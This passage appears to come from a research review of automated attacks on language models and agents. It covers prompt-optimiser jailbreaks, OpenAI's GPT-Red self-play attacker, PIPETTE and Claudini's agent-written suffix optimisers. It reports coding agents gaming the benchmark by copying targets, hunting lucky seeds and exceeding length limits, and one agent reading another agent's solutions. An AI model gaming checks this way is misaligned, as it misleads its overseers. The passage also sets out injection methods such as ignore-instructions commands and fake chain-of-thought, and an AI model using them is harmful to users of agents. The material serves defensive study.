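| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden check | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | Search | 89% |

The search results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task rather than a success rate. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks.

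The table can't be used to rank the attackers either, because the team chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence and used the gradient attack only on RPO. RPO is therefore the only defence on which the two lines of research can be compared directly, and their success rates were similar, at 98% for a trained attacker model and 96% for GCG.

Even in this comparison, the attacks differed in more than the optimiser, so the two-point difference is no evidence that reinforcement learning is the better method. The attacker model had no safety training and was given the methods section of the RPO paper. It made 32 separate series of five attempts on each request. Its reward combined the probability of a chosen text with a judge's score, whereas GCG used only the target-text loss.

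The result counts strongly against RPO. In Zhou and colleagues' own adaptive test, GCG succeeded at most 1% of the time. The two tests used different requests, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not a jump to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also saw no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without prompt-based defences.

### People against search

People did best in the only other direct comparison. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios were also used to test the search attack. In each of those 29, at least one participant succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

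This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search was run only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. One skilled person and one automated run therefore seem roughly comparable, and a crowd is much better than either. Running the search several times would probably narrow the gap, since its results varied a lot between runs.

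The experiments with GPT-5 Mini show that a fixed test can be badly misleading. A standard attack template never worked on the model, even with no defence, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 69% with prompt sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search beat both defences at least 95% of the time, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of defence. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

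Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed and only training that kept generating new attacks produced robustness. Even that robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. RPO and R2D2 also kept generating new attacks, but RPO covered three kinds and R2D2 one, and both failed against attackers with more freedom.

Newer defences that change a model's weights have done better. A separately trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against *SecOPD* (2026), a defence against prompt injection. The same kind of attacker succeeded 94.0% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 97.9% against an undefended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the most successful of six adaptive attacks worked 7.5% of the time on one model and 5.0% on another.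 These tests are much stronger than those most earlier defences faced. But each result comes from the defence's own developers, as RPO's 0% did, and an independent team may find better attacks.

### Pointing an ordinary prompt optimiser at harm

RPO used an attack algorithm for protection. Researchers have also built attacks from tools made for other purposes. GCG was based partly on AutoPrompt's method of searching for factual knowledge, and Nasr and colleagues built their search attack on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of a system that had found better algorithms for multiplying matrices.

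Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, did this with even less adaptation. They used DSPy, a programming framework where a developer chooses a metric, such as accuracy on a task, and an optimiser rewrites the prompts to improve it. For the metric, they substituted a danger score from 0 to 1 that GPT-5.1 gave each response.

They tried three of DSPy's optimisers. As *REPRO* explains, MIPROv2 uses a statistical model of past results to choose instructions, while GEPA has a language model reflect in words on what worked and keeps a varied set of candidates. The third, SIMBA, ran for up to four steps on batches of 16 requests. All three searched for one system prompt to raise the average score across 150 harmful requests, and they needed only black-box access to the target model.

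| Target model | No optimiser | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

On Qwen 3 8B, the average rose from 0.09 to 0.79. Under the judge's instructions, a score between 0.6 and 0.9 means the response gives practically useful help towards a harmful goal. Because the scores measure level of danger, an average of 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of attacks succeeded.

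SIMBA scored highest on every model. Shamsi and colleagues rank GEPA second, but MIPROv2 beat it on Qwen and Llama. The optimisers also had different budgets, so the ranking may not reflect the methods themselves. Gemini's score was already 0.645 under the starting prompt, which told every model to always answer the question, so its small increase isn't a sign of robustness.

The exact scores may be unreliable because the same judge guided the search and measured the result, and the researchers checked only 25 responses by hand. The paper also doesn't say whether they tested the prompts on requests outside the 150. Judge error is unlikely to explain all of the large increases on Qwen and Llama, since the examples show models moving from refusals to detailed harmful answers. But the attack requires control of the system prompt, which developers building on a model have and ordinary chatbot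 users usually don't.

Defenders can use the same optimisers. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used GEPA to write a suffix that discourages AI agents from saving false memories planted by an attacker. With the suffix, the attack succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 38% of the time on Kimi K2.5, and both models still saved all the legitimate memories in the test. However, the attack used in the final stage of optimisation had not adapted to the defence. Given what happened to RPO, the 1% is best read as applying only to attacks that have not adapted to the defence.

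## GPT-Red (2026): an attacker and its defenders trained together

OpenAI has trained an attacker and its target model jointly on a very large scale, as Perez and colleagues suggested. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. They call it the largest published training run devoted to safety. Two of the lead authors, Eric Wallace and Nikhil Kandpal, had also worked on the 2019 universal triggers.

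GPT-Red mainly attacks through indirect and direct prompt injection. Indirect injections are hidden in material that an agent reads, and direct injections are user messages that try to override the developer's higher-ranking instructions. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and multi-turn attacks.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier use of reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent. Precursors of GPT-Red then supplied attacks for training each new production model. This began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

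### The rewards and the rules

For indirect injections, the two rewards are roughly

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=V\,A,\qquad R_{\text{defender}}=U\,(1-A)$$

*V* is 1 if the attack obeyed the rules, *A* is 1 if the agent did what the attacker wanted, and *U* is 1 if the agent finished the user's task. All three are otherwise 0. If the agent stops working at the first suspicious sentence, neither it nor the attacker gets any reward. A chatbot can refuse a harmful request, but an agent has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the email or web page.

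An attack is valid if it changes only what a realistic attacker could control. GPT-Red may edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It can replace a search result, for example, but it can't change how the search tool works or edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent. Programs and language models check whether each attack is valid, and in some tasks they also check its format and length. An invalid attack scores 0.

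Without these rules, the attacker would use easier attacks that reveal no weakness. For example, agents are supposed to obey their users, so an attacker that could rewrite the user's message would succeed almost every time. Training on such attacks could also harm the defender, which could resist them only by ceasing to obey the user. For jailbreaks, OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and merely ask for a translation or similar change. Many of the exact strings that Li and colleagues' investigator elicited had this flaw.

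The validity checks don't guarantee that a success is meaningful. In one direct-injection task, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted the reply as a violation, though few people would call it a security failure. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this. Another attack asked for a data structure nested 50 levels deep, which makes a model likely to mismatch the brackets and break an instruction to produce valid output. That would be a real error, but it has little to do with whose instructions the model follows.

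### One round of self-play

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which models train against each other, so the opposition gets harder as they improve. In an invented example, an agent is comparing hotel prices for a user, and a round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a starting set of files and a defender. Here the task is the price comparison.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker. GPT-Red may edit one hotel's web page, and has to make the agent send the user's calendar to an outside address. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original page.
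3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks whether the final attack is valid.
5. It inserts the attack into the web page and lets the defender continue from there.
6. It scores both models. The attacker needs the calendar to have been sent, and the defender needs to have kept the calendar private and compared the prices.
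7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI built most of the training environments from tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills. The program pauses an agent mid-task and lets the attacker edit what the agent is about to read. The tasks include web browsing, email and calendars, functions defined by developers, coding, and using a computer through screenshots. Converting existing tasks takes much less work than writing attack scenarios by hand, and it lets the safety training expand as agents learn to do new things.

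In controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current attack, then recovered as the attacker found another. Most early attacks were commands to ignore previous instructions. A more complex "fake chain-of-thought" attack appeared later. It imitates the defender's reasoning, so the defender treats the planted conclusion as one it had already reached.

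### Learning from each attempt

GPT-Red makes its attempts in sequence, with access to the earlier results, rather than making independent attempts and keeping the best one. Wallace and colleagues compared these approaches using an attacker with no special training, on tasks that required making a GPT-5 model break its developer's instructions. With the same number of queries, sequential attempts succeeded more often, and the gap was largest when the attacker had many queries.

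For example, one defender had to keep a four-digit PIN secret, and GPT-Red found it by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. If an attacker can get a defender to answer yes-or-no questions about such a PIN, 14 well-chosen questions are enough to identify it among the 10,000 possibilities, while 14 independent guesses would find it about 0.14% of the time. Most attacks don't allow such systematic narrowing, but the attacker can usually still learn something from a failed attempt about what to change.

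GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variants at once, so it doesn't have to read every result in full. In some environments, it receives the probabilities of the defender's tokens as well as the text. It doesn't use gradients.

Wallace and colleagues regard adversarial-suffix methods as "distinct and complementary" to their own. They object that suffix searches often need white-box access, use many queries and transfer poorly to new models. The objections about access and transfer fit what happened with GCG. The number of queries is a weaker contrast, because GPT-Red also queries the defender repeatedly, and its training used far more compute than any suffix search. A suffix search may still find gibberish inputs that a language model wouldn't write.

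### Why there are many defenders

When OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths rewards the attacker for adapting to each one. If one attack works on three of nine defenders, an attacker that always uses it earns a third of the possible reward, while one that probes each defender and chooses a suitable attack could earn nearly all of it.

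To test whether this happened, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the others, so the attacker had tailored at least some of them. But this doesn't show how many different attacks it could produce against any one defender.

Letting the defenders learn probably helps too. Attackers trained against a frozen model did worse on models they hadn't seen and were more prone to mode collapse. Later versions of the self-play attacker were generally better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. But in Tava's experiments, a single learning defender seemed only to delay mode collapse, which makes the variety of defenders more important.

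### How well GPT-Red attacks

The final model started from GPT-5.5, trained against OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5, and found working attacks on all of them. OpenAI also replayed attacks from this training against GPT versions the model hadn't trained against. These attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, across 41 scenarios. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. In OpenAI's replica of the competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

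This reverses the result of the competition Nasr and colleagues ran, in which people did better than an automated search. But GPT-Red had the advantage of an entire training run spent attacking OpenAI's models, while the participants divided their efforts among 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden. The participants also usually had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack, and OpenAI doesn't say in either account whether GPT-Red had to do the same. An ordinary GPT-5.5 matched the people with a single attack and no queries, and did much better once it could query the defender. So some of the gap comes from the search procedure, and the rest from GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

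The training mattered most on hard tasks. In one exercise, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 both tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They could apply what they learned in one scenario to the next. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a close simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Its message included false information suggesting that a trusted administrator had sent it. The result is more convincing than another benchmark score, but an outside attacker might not have such an accurate simulation to practise on.

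Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that some injections in simulations led agents to copy the malicious instructions into their own emails and files, much like a computer worm. OpenAI disclosed the finding in September and saw no effects outside the simulations.

### GPT-5.6 after training on the attacks

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play. The results depend heavily on the test.

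| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition scenarios | Over 96% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | 100% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 95.9% |
| Strongest held-out attacks, and new datasets and domains | Just over 50% to 89% |

The 99.95% figure, from the announcement, is the least informative because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. The last row is a harder test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each broad type of task, and all agentic coding tasks, out of training. Scoring errors make a perfect result impossible on some tests, but the model clearly still has weaknesses.

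GPT-5.6 was a large improvement over GPT-5.1, which had resisted only 5.2% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks. But the two models differ in many ways besides training on GPT-Red's attacks, so a smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. OpenAI trained defenders against three attackers: an ordinary prompted model, the same model with permission to query the defender, and an attacker learning through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender.

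OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities didn't suffer and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. This matters because a model can look safer if it is less capable or refuses more requests.

The test in the competition scenarios was adaptive because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6, but GPT-Red had already finished training. Training a new attacker directly against GPT-5.6 would be a tougher test and, judging by the history of defences such as RPO, would probably find more weaknesses. Outsiders can't repeat the existing tests because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse.

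### Smaller systems

Several published systems train attackers and defenders together on models small enough for other researchers to use. They mostly deal with jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Self-RedTeam, from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), trains a single model that alternates between attacking and defending in a zero-sum game.

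AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), uses separate attacker and defender models with separate goals. The paper argues that the contest shouldn't be zero-sum because the two goals aren't exact opposites. For example, the defender has to stay helpful as well as safe.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared these systems with their own, using the same 7-billion-parameter defender. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, and the last shows how often the defender answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

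| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| Microsoft, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Microsoft, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame produced the safest defender but also the one most likely to refuse harmless requests. In the Microsoft system, the larger attacker produced a safer defender. Giving the attacker some training first also helped on average, because a defender learns little from easily beating an untrained attacker. Removing a model's refusals wasn't enough to make it a strong attacker. Llama 3.1 8B without its refusals succeeded against GPT-4.1 on only about 14% of requests, while the trained single-turn attackers succeeded on 70% to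 80%.

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train the judge along with the attacker and defender. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a response that is both safe and helpful, so refusing everything isn't the best strategy. The attacker trains against several target models and loses reward when an attack resembles its earlier successes. Over training, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8% to 67.8%. The success rate of a standard set of jailbreaks against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, while the defender's scores on general reasoning tests changed little. The judge learns from majority votes among other models, so it could still inherit errors those models share.

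### When more attacks are the same attack

Developers often measure an automated attacker by how many successful attacks it finds. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PIPETTE* that this number is a poor guide to how much a defender will learn from those attacks. In November 2026, they reported a comparison of two attackers trained by reinforcement learning: RL-Hammer and the attacker from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026).

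Each attacker tried to hijack two small models on 560 agent tasks. He and colleagues then trained the models on the successful attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating the model's behaviour when no attack was present. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks the models hadn't seen, including two searches that could make about 250 attempts per task. The last two columns give the success rate of the most successful of these three attacks, so lower is better. PIPETTE-Red is the researchers' own attacker.

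| Model | Attacker | Training tasks broken | Attacks found | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
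| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on its attacks gave a weaker defender in three of four comparisons. Most of the differences are tiny; 27.5% against 25.0%, for example, is a difference of one task out of 40. Only the gap on Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, is large enough to be interesting. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. The figures therefore reflect known weaknesses rather than ordinary use.

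He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept repeating a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers are trained with methods that encourage variety, but these methods measure only variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Beutel and colleagues had tried to reward variety in tactics in 2024, though they measured it from embeddings of the whole attack.

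PIPETTE-Red uses a language model to explain how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then compresses thousands of explanations into a small dictionary of strategies. For a new attack *x*, a grader estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how completely the dictionary *D* already explains it, and the attacker earns an extra reward of

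$$r_{\text{new}}=A\,\big(1-\mathrm{ES}(D,x)\big)$$

ES is the grader's score, and *A* is again 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. A reworded old attack or a novel attack that fails earns almost nothing extra. The program rebuilds the dictionary regularly and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacker can't gain by returning to them later.

The same score provides evidence of mode collapse. He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's discoveries explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE-Red's rose to about 0.60. Defenders trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks also had the lowest hijacking rate in all four comparisons. But PIPETTE-Red also found the most attacks, so its success could be due to their number, their variety or both. A better test would train defenders on sets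 of attacks that are equal in size and differ only in how many strategies they use.

The experiments also show that rewarding an agent for finishing its task may not be enough to keep it useful. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, it completed 25.8%, although its reward had the same form as GPT-Red's defender reward above. One possible reason is that a single score for a long task doesn't tell the agent which step went wrong. PIPETTE therefore adds a score for each token $y_j$ the agent writes:

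$$r(y_j)=\log\frac{p(y_j\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(y_j\mid\text{told to obey the injection})}$$

With this score and training to check each action against the user's request, the model completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks. The full method also resisted the two searches fairly well, and they succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks across three models. On one of those models, the searches succeeded 15% and 30% of the time against SecOPD, compared with 2.5% and 5% against PIPETTE. SecOPD's developers had reported a 9.0% attack success rate in a different test. PIPETTE's figures also come from its own developers, and both searches used a small 4-billion-parameter model as the attacker.

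GPT-Red could also have the problem of repeating attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe no explicit reward for new strategies and rely on the mixture of defenders to produce variety. They read the attacks and report that GPT-Red varies them even within a single environment. GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks written by people is some evidence that the training covered more than a few tricks. The criticism also applies less directly to GPT-Red, because RL-Hammer and PISmith each attacked a single frozen model in this study. OpenAI could check by measuring the coverage of strategies in GPT-Red's attacks, as He and colleagues did, and publishing how it changed during training.

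## Claudini (2026): coding agents that search for better attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, a coding agent writes a better optimiser, which then finds the attack, whereas GPT-Red learned to write better attacks itself. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the code for 33 published methods of choosing a suffix's tokens, including GCG, and asked it to improve on them. They took the idea from *autoresearch*, a project Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites the code that trains a small language model.

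### A search inside a search

An attack method *M* takes a model *p* and a target text *t* and returns a suffix. GCG is one such method. Normally the method is fixed and the program looks for a suffix. Here the agent looks for the method whose suffixes have the lowest average target-text loss *L* over a set of targets:

$$M^{*}=\arg\min_{M}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L\big(M(p,t_j),\,t_j\big)$$

Scoring one method therefore means running a complete suffix search for every target. The agent works in a loop:

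1. It reads the code and results of earlier methods, along with its own notes.
2. It proposes a variant and writes it as a Python program.
3. It runs the variant on the training targets with a fixed compute budget.
4. It inspects the losses, notes what to try next and starts again.

The budget counts arithmetic operations because counting rounds would be unfair. GCG uses nearly all its compute to test swaps, while some other methods take many gradient steps that each need little compute. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. In the main experiment, each search had 10<sup>17</sup> operations, enough for a few hundred rounds of ordinary GCG on a 7-billion-parameter model.

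### Ten random tokens

In the main experiment, the optimiser had to find a 15-token suffix that made a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contained only this suffix.

The meaning of a suffix can help it attack a chatbot. For example, a suffix that asks for a reply beginning with "Sure" makes that reply more likely. Some methods also penalise refusal phrases or put extra weight on the first word. These tricks can make a mediocre optimiser look good, but they don't help when the target is ten unrelated tokens, so the researchers removed most of them from the earlier methods before comparing them. A high loss also can't be explained by an impossible target, because a fifteen-token suffix has room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them, although none of the methods found such a suffix by searching.

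Claude Opus 4.6 worked first on Qwen 2.5 7B, then on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The researchers moved it to the next model when progress stalled. Claude's lowest loss on the Qwen training targets was 0.12. The losses appear to be averages per token, in which case 0.12 corresponds to a typical probability of about 89% for each target token. Assigning equal probability to each of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.

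The table shows losses on targets the agent had not seen. The agent never worked on the last two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. ADC is a 2024 method that the agent built on, and "tuned" means a program called Optuna adjusted the method's settings.

| Attack algorithm | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
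| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 |
| Best tuned method on average | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| Claude's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

Version 82 averages 1.85 across the five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. Most of this lead comes from Qwen and Llama 3. On Llama 2, tuned GCG did better than any of Claude's methods in the paper's comparison, even though the agent had run more than 40 experiments on that model. On Gemma 2 2B, the unmodified published version of ADC did best. Claude found a better optimiser for some models, but the older methods are still worth trying on others.

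### From random text to prompt injection

Claudini next tested the new algorithms against a real defence, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama models to answer the user's request and ignore instructions planted in the accompanying data. The test used 50 ordinary requests, each with a planted instruction and a 20-token suffix in the data. An attack succeeded if the model output one fixed word instead of answering.

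On the 70-billion-parameter model, Claude's best method succeeded on all 50 requests, as did one written by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model run in the same loop. The best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 41 (82%). The first version of the paper, in March 2026, reported 56% for the best earlier method, so the advantage is considerably smaller than it first appeared. The nine-request gap is still unlikely to be luck.

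The algorithm ran again on Meta-SecAlign, with full access to its weights, and found new suffixes. The paper calls this result "transfer", although no suffix was carried over from another model. The result is unusually direct evidence that attack algorithms can be reused, because the agents developed them without seeing a prompt injection or the defended model.

However, the two objectives were fairly similar. Both experiments minimised the target-text loss, and only the model, prompt and target text changed. An algorithm reused for a different form of objective can perform poorly, as REINFORCE-GCG did on random tokens. *Claudini* doesn't show that its algorithms would work well with a judge's score or for activating a neuron. Meta-SecAlign is also built on Llama 3 models, and Llama 3 8B was one of the two models on which Claude's methods had their largest lead.

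The 100% success rate was against a defence already known to be vulnerable. Chen and colleagues report that ordinary GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against their 70B model, compared with 98.1% without the defence, and they say it remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues had already raised the success rate against it from the 2% reported for fixed attacks to 96%.

The result may also overstate what an attacker could do by planting text. The optimiser chose token IDs, which the model received directly. If someone converts the tokens to text and pastes it into a document, the tokenizer may split the text into different tokens. The researchers didn't require suffixes to survive this conversion and say that some may not.

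### Old ideas, combined and tuned

Claude's best methods are based on ADC rather than GCG. Like PGD, ADC uses gradients to adjust a mixture of tokens at each position. It gradually narrows each mixture to a single token. Claude combined ADC with a trick from *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that scales the gradient as it passes back through the model's layers.

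On new Qwen targets, an early version of Claude's combination reached a loss of 0.63, compared with 8.62 for ADC and 5.24 for ADC with tuned settings. Kimi arrived at the same algorithm in a separate run, with different settings. This is some evidence that the combination is good, though both agents started from the same library.

Claude wrote 124 versions in the random-target run, at least 87 of which only changed the settings of an earlier version. Most of the structural changes merged published methods, and the more unusual ones often failed. When the agent let parallel searches vote on tokens, for example, the loss was 8.3. Its most original idea was to replace some tokens at random when a search stopped improving. The best version with this feature reached a loss of 0.37, which is good but well above 0.12. The researchers say they saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They suggest that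 their setup may be partly responsible, because the agent had to run a complete attack each time, while a person would also test half-formed ideas and examine failures closely.

The agent did much better when it started with the library of all 33 methods, reaching a best loss of 0.12, compared with 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. If these are per-token losses, they correspond to typical token probabilities of 89% and 12%. The agent could still improve GCG without the library, since even tuned GCG had a loss of 5.32 on new Qwen targets. That comparison isn't exact, because the 2.12 was on training targets. But most of the progress depended on ideas that were already published. The agent may also remember some of that literature from its training, so the 2.12 doesn't measure what it could do with no knowledge of the field.

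### Editing code against tuning settings

Optuna provides a useful comparison because it can only change a method's settings, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones. The researchers gave it 100 trials for each of 25 methods, 2,500 in all, while each agent had 100 experiments. They tuned only on Qwen, so the fairest comparison is also on Qwen:

| Source of the best method | Loss on training targets | Loss on new targets |
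|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, without a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Optuna, on an existing method | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

Claude and Kimi beat Optuna easily, GPT-5.5 beat it narrowly on new targets, and GLM 5.1 lost to it. The paper seems to report a single main run for each agent, so repeating the experiment could easily change their ranking.

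The agents' advantage probably doesn't come from better tuning. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) used Karpathy's original task and had classical programs and language models adjust the same fixed set of settings. The classical programs consistently beat the language models, which had trouble keeping track of earlier trials. A hybrid, in which a language model could see the classical program's internal state, did best. Claude and Kimi made their largest gains by taking a component from one method and putting it into another, which Optuna can't do. It would make sense to let an agent change the structure of an algorithm and leave the settings to a program like Optuna.

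### When the agents gamed the benchmark

GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the target, so its program could start the search with the target already copied into the suffix. This produced a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of any agent's method, but on Meta-SecAlign the method did worse than the best tuned earlier method. Because the targets were random, a method could not benefit from their meaning, but it could still benefit from copying them. Jones and colleagues had closed a similar loophole in ARCA by forbidding prompts to share tokens with their outputs. The Claudini researchers told GPT-5.5 not to use the shortcut and left the method out of the main comparison.

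In a separate run against a single safety-filter model, the best agent-written method succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. An earlier run against the same model produced the most persistent cheating. After about 95 versions, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to search for lucky random seeds, exceed the permitted suffix length and start each search from the best suffix of the last one. These tricks cut the training loss from about 1.19 to 0.03 but didn't help on new requests. At least 92 of the run's 189 versions pursued them.

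During the GCG-only experiment, GPT-5.5 also noticed that a Claude run was using the same GPUs. It read Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them, which would have defeated the purpose of starting from GCG alone. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

Testing on new targets revealed which results depended on lucky seeds, but it didn't reveal GPT-5.5's shortcut, which works on any target. Only a person reading the code or a test on a different task could expose the shortcut, so the loop's results still need checking even though it can run without supervision.

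### AutoRISE and attacks in ordinary language

Gautam and colleagues at Microsoft published AutoRISE a month after *Claudini* first appeared. Their agent is also Claude Code with Opus 4.6, but it edits a program that uses language models to write readable attacks. The method needs no gradients, only access to models through their ordinary interfaces. The agent keeps an edit if it raises the score and otherwise undoes it. Attack success makes up 60% of the score, and variety, novelty and coverage of different harms and models make up the rest in equal parts. An attack counts as successful if at least two of three judges from different companies rate it a success.

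The researchers ran the agent three times against GPT-4.1 with different permissions. When it could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique, attacks succeeded 46% of the time in the last 13 of 30 rounds. When it could also add new prompt templates, the rate was 64%, and with full control of the program it was 79%. This fits the comparison with Optuna. However, they tested each set of permissions only once, and the best single rounds with templates and with full control were almost equal, at 83% and 85%.

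AutoRISE's main result is an average success rate of 40.0% on five models that the agent hadn't worked on, compared with 23.0% for the strongest existing set of attacks. The 17-point gain is very uneven:

| Model | AutoRISE | Strongest existing set on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.0% | 24.6% |
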